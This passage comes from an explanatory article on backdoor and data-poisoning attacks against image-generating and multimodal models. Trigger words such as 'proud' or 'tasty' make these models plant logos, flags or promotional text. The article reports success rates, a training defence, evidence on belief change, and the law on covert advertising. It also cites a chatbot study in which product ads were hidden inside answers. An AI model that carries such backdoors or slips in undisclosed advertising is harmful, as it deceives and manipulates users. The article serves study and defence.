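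| "cool", smoking | Altered model | 59.9% | 63.7% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| "tasty", McDonald's | Altered model | 46.4% | 35.3% | 43.8% | 42.0% |

This is one of the better-measured attacks. The researchers inserted the trigger into 1,000 test prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users. Unaltered models never produced the targets, so the backdoor accounts for the whole success rate. Without the trigger, the altered models produced the targets in at most 2.6% of images for these six backdoors. People gave 48,000 ratings across the study, and an image counted as a success only if they were sure it showed the target.

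The rates are lower than the 88% or more reported for some diffusion attacks, but those results came from different judges and easier prompts, so the new design isn't necessarily safer. The pear logo did worst among the targets planted through data, probably because the models could already generate a rainbow flag but had to learn the logo from the poisoned pictures. If so, new brands would gain less from this kind of attack than famous ones.

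Unlike plain image generators, Liquid and Janus-Pro also write text, so an attacker can make them follow the picture with a message that supports it, such as praise for a brand and a link. The flag and the matching text both appeared in 90.3% of Janus-Pro's answers to prompts with "proud". For McDonald's, the joint rate was 41% to 43%. Braun and colleagues argue that people find a claim more credible when text and picture agree, but they didn't test this on readers.

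The text depends mainly on the picture. When the researchers trained the model to link the message directly to the trigger word, the joint success rate on Janus-Pro fell from 90.3% to 22.7%, apparently because the long series of image tokens in between weakened the word's influence. This suggests that companies that accidentally train on poisoned data could defend against the attack by using each pair of picture and text in both directions, so that the poisoned pairs give the model conflicting training signals. On Liquid, this cut the joint success rate for "freedom" from 57.2% to 2.4%. The defence works by breaking the link between picture and message, so it would not remove a backdoor that only adds a logo.

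### From seeing a picture to believing it

All these rates describe pictures. An advertiser or propagandist needs a change in people, and no published study of these backdoors has measured one.

The best evidence that pictures can shift beliefs comes from ordinary web searches. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault et al., 2024) examined more than a million online images and found that they were more gender-biased than text from the same sites. In the study's experiment, which used a nationally representative sample of Americans, people who searched Google for images of occupations afterwards held more gender-biased beliefs about those occupations than people who searched for written descriptions.

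The experiment compared pictures with text, but a backdoor changes which pictures people see. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* addresses this more directly by showing people either a diverse or an undiverse set of AI-generated faces. The undiverse sets increased racial and gender bias and the diverse ones reduced it, even when the pictures were labelled as AI-generated. This is good evidence that the content of generated images affects viewers and that such labels offer little protection.

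The study did not test a backdoor. Its participants saw a concentrated set of faces chosen by the researchers, while someone using a backdoored model would see a few affected pictures scattered among many normal ones. People who write their own prompts also know what they had in mind, so they may reject a picture that doesn't fit it, or they may trust the picture more because they asked for it. An experiment could test whether a backdoor changes beliefs by giving people either a clean or a backdoored generator for several weeks and comparing their beliefs afterwards.

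Advertising attacks usually rely on the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people liked unfamiliar words, symbols and faces more after seeing them more often. Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, a modest effect that accounts for about 7% of the differences in how much people like something. A 2017 review by Montoya and colleagues found that liking eventually falls again with repeated exposure.

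The same person has to see the logo repeatedly, so a large total number of images is not enough. At a success rate of 88%, someone who generates one burger image a month would see the planted brand about ten times a year. The silent logo appears in 10.5% of images, so a user would need to generate about 95 to see it ten times. A trigger pair such as "doctor" and "reading" is so rare in prompts that most users would never see the planted feature twice.

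Even ten exposures might do little for a brand like McDonald's, which people already see everywhere. An unknown brand has more to gain from familiarity, but its logo is harder to plant and more conspicuous. Liking a logo also doesn't necessarily lead to buying the product, and none of the studies of brand attacks measured purchases, recall or whether users noticed the logo while using the generator.

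*GenAI Advertising* (2024) provides some evidence on hidden advertising in AI output, though only for text. Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot, some versions of which worked product recommendations into their answers. Participants had difficulty recognising the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained them. If images work the same way, users may not mind a hidden logo, and few will report it.

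### Open and hidden advertising

A provider that wants money from advertisers can now seek it openly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said the advertisements would be labelled, appear separately from the answers and not influence them. A planted logo, by contrast, has no label, appears inside the image and changes its content.

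The law generally requires advertising to be identifiable as such. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format misleads people about whether it is an advertisement. In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires businesses to make a commercial purpose clear unless it is obvious from the context, and prohibits paid promotion disguised as editorial content. A brand that pays for secret logos would probably face legal trouble, as would the provider.

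It is less certain how these rules apply to a logo inside a generated picture. The FTC declined in 2005 to require an on-screen notice for product placement on television, and a company could compare the logo to that. The comparison is weak because viewers know that a studio chose what to put in a film, whereas users of a generator believe that the picture follows their own prompt.

A large provider that ran a hidden campaign would risk legal trouble and scandal for a benefit that nobody has measured, while labelled advertisements bring in money openly. The Y-Tech scenario is therefore less likely than when Vice and colleagues proposed it in 2023, but still possible, since a brand might pay extra for advertising that users can't recognise and skip. The rules do little to deter someone who uploads an adapter anonymously, because somebody must first discover the backdoor and then identify its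 maker.

A label beside the picture tells the person who typed the prompt that it contains advertising, but the label is lost when that person saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. People who see it there see the logo without the label, as with a covert advertisement.
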